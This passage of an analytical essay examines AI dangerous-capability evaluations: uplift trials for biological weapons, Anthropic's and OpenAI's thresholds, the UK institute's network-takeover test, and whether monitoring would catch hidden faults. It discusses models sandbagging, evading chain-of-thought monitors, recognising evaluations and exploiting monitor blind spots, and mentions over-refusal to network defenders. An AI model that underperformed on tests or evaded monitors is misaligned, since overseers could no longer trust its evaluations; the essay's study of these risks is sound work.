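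The number of challenges determines whether a score of 22% is enough to show that the model's true success rate is below the limit. If the model solved 11 of 50, the 95% range for its true success rate runs from about 13% to 35%, which extends past the limit. If it solved 44 of 200, the range would be about 17% to 28%, which is entirely below the limit.

Goemans and colleagues also list ways in which the argument could fail. Capture-the-flag challenges may be poor predictors of real attacks, and evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does poorly. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer's list of risks could be incomplete. The template treats each claim as either true or false, and its designers suggest attaching probabilities to claims in future. For example, if an argument needs five independent assumptions and the developer is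 95% sure of each, the probability that all five are true is only 0.95⁵, or 77%.

### Claude Opus 4 and the novices

In 2025 Anthropic applied the evaluators' rule to Claude Opus 4. The company's policy required stricter safeguards (ASL-3) for a model that could substantially help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Opus 4 *System card* describes trials with human participants, questioning by experts, virology problems and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it released it under ASL-3. In a press report reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Kaplan said of making something like COVID: "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

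A much larger trial began soon afterwards. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic (including Opus 4), Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

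Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%), so the main result was null. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the group without AI. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

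The trial is fairly good evidence that these models didn't make typical novices several times more successful. It is weak evidence against a smaller effect, because so few people completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial with these completion rates would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Someone who initially thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely should still give the doubling a probability of about 40% after the null result.

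The novices may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The result is weak evidence about trained biologists, later models or models with specialised tools, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. It also doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to be cautious. The company had to decide before anyone had run the trial, and a test that would usually miss a doubling of the odds couldn't have ruled out the capability.

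### Known weapons but not novel ones

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Claude Mythos 5.1 received the same rating, which Anthropic said it held "with some uncertainty". Reviewers at MCNAIR found that this negative rating rested mostly on attempts by experts and non-experts to get dangerous help from the model. The model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and technical advice with the right degree of confidence. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026.

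These failures are relevant because the threshold concerns expert judgement, which a multiple-choice test can't measure well. But the evidence for them is people's impressions of a model's advice, and nobody knows how often such sessions would miss the ability in a model that had it. Fine-tuning helps less than usual because evaluators have no demonstrations of inventing a new weapon to train the model on. A rating below CB-2 also rules out less than it may seem to, since a model can be very useful to experts without replacing them. Anthropic gave the earlier Mythos 5 that rating even though it thought the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

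### The claim about covert capabilities

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 makes a different kind of inability claim. It says that Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger internal model are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to test and oversee them.

Anthropic often argues that a fault is unlikely because nobody has observed it, so much of the rest of the report depends on this point. As with a failed test, seeing nothing is weak evidence if the monitoring would probably have missed the fault. Suppose there is initially a 20% chance of a serious hidden fault. If monitoring finds nothing, that chance falls to about 1% if it would catch such a fault 95% of the time, but only to about 17% if it would catch one 20% of the time.

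Anthropic points to earlier models, trained in similar ways, that showed no severe and widespread misbehaviour. When its researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave widely, the misbehaviour was easy to notice. The company also argues that a model attempting harm would probably try more than once, giving monitors several chances to detect it. Anthropic also tests directly for covert abilities, and reported that those it observed in Claude Opus 5 did not reduce its confidence.

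The clean record of earlier models can't support the claim by itself, because it is reassuring only if those models couldn't hide their faults. The argument from repeated attempts is better, but it assumes that each attempt's chance of being caught is independent of the others. If so, monitors that catch 30% of attempts will catch at least one of ten about 97% of the time. But a model that has found a blind spot could use it all ten times. Like any capability test, the direct tests could miss a capability if the model underperforms.

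Anthropic concedes some of this. It describes sandbagging as inherently hard to detect. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute. A hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had also made it less sure that serious misbehaviour would be obvious. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

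### OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI calls its highest level of cyber capability "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In August 2026, before releasing its first Astra model, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached this level. It strengthened its safeguards while testing continued.

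By November OpenAI no longer had to argue from uncertainty. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that both new models met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released them anyway, so its case for safety now depends on safeguards and on vetting the people who get fuller access. Clymer and colleagues expected this change from arguing that a model is incapable of causing serious harm to arguing that control measures prevent it.

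OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in biology, one level below Critical, which is still a claim that the model lacks Critical capabilities. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some of the evidence. Two experts in pandemic science tried a version without safeguards and found that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. They used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge. The result is therefore relevant to amateurs, but it is much weaker evidence about a skilled team that would question the model persistently. In another test, the model carried out weeks of simulated laboratory work, but OpenAI has not decided what result would be worrying, so the test can't rule out any dangerous capability.

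OpenAI also reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. These results bear on Anthropic's claim. Mowshowitz doubts that the model is Critical in biology, but says he isn't very confident, partly because it may have underperformed.

### How quickly a negative result ages

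In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network that the UK AI Security Institute had simulated. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices, and its designers did not plant a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds the times and costs.

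| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring capability but doesn't show what the public can do with the models. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, the network had automated defences but no security staff watching it, and it was smaller than most company networks. A set-up mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended, although they had no passwords. The test therefore shows that the Astra models can take over a well-defended network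 from a foothold inside it, but not that they could break in from outside or avoid alert defenders.

The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol is less conclusive than the successes. The institute says that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even if it couldn't have, a correct inability argument for Sol could have been no help to a network's owners in predicting the attacks they would face that winter. OpenAI released Sol in July, and by mid-November the institute was watching GPT-6.2 Astra succeed every time.

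The security company Irregular had also tested GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for Sol, but that neither model solved an "Elite" one. This doesn't conflict with the British result, because the targets were different. But anyone who concluded from it that GPT-6 Astra couldn't defeat a hardened network would have been wrong about Zero Energy.

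The faster models improve, the sooner an exclusion can expire. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend. Suppose a dangerous attack takes a human eight times as long as the longest tasks that current models complete reliably. Models would reach that length after three doublings, which take 24 months at the older rate and about 14 at the newer one. A developer who had used the older rate to set an expiry date in November 2025 would have had to bring it forward by about ten months in February 2026.

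### Costs, self-assessment and judgement

Restricting a model as if it had every dangerous capability that nobody can rule out makes it less useful to people with good reasons for using it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many network defenders have met high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such programmes lower K, the cost of the safeguards in the earlier formula, without removing the safeguards for everyone else. But whoever runs them must also keep attackers from passing the vetting.

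A more serious objection is that companies mostly evaluate their own models. They choose the tests, set the thresholds and lose money if a model doesn't qualify for release. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic changed its description of the CB-2 threshold. The old wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet.

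Outside checks answer part of this objection. The British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic let METR read five passages omitted from the public version. Companies also publish embarrassing findings about themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in the August Risk Report. Staff who read the most suspicious conversations found no clearly concerning misuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, counts such openness in the company's favour, provided the company isn't leaving out the worst findings, which outsiders can't easily check.

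The hardest problem arises when models pass all the stand-in tasks. Since these tasks are easier than the real harm, passing them doesn't prove a model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer use them to argue that it is safe. The August Risk Report still rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but with less confidence because models had reached the top of its best tests. Since February 2026, Anthropic has put less weight on whether a model crosses a particular line and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with that model's rating but thought the process for reaching such ratings was breaking down.

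The evaluators' own rule is that a developer who has run out of informative tests should treat the capability as present. gentic.news argues that company thresholds tend to work the other way, because missing measurements bias the verdict towards "not crossed". It suggests intermediate warning levels that would call for more caution before the evidence is conclusive.

Anthropic has sometimes avoided the difficulty by acting as if a threshold had been crossed. For models more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write sabotage risk reports that met its stricter standard for AI research, "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments" of what the models could do. It also introduced protections against known and novel weapons for Mythos 5, although it had concluded that the model did not reach the CB-2 threshold. If the safeguards are the same either way, wrongly concluding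 that a threshold has not been crossed does much less damage.
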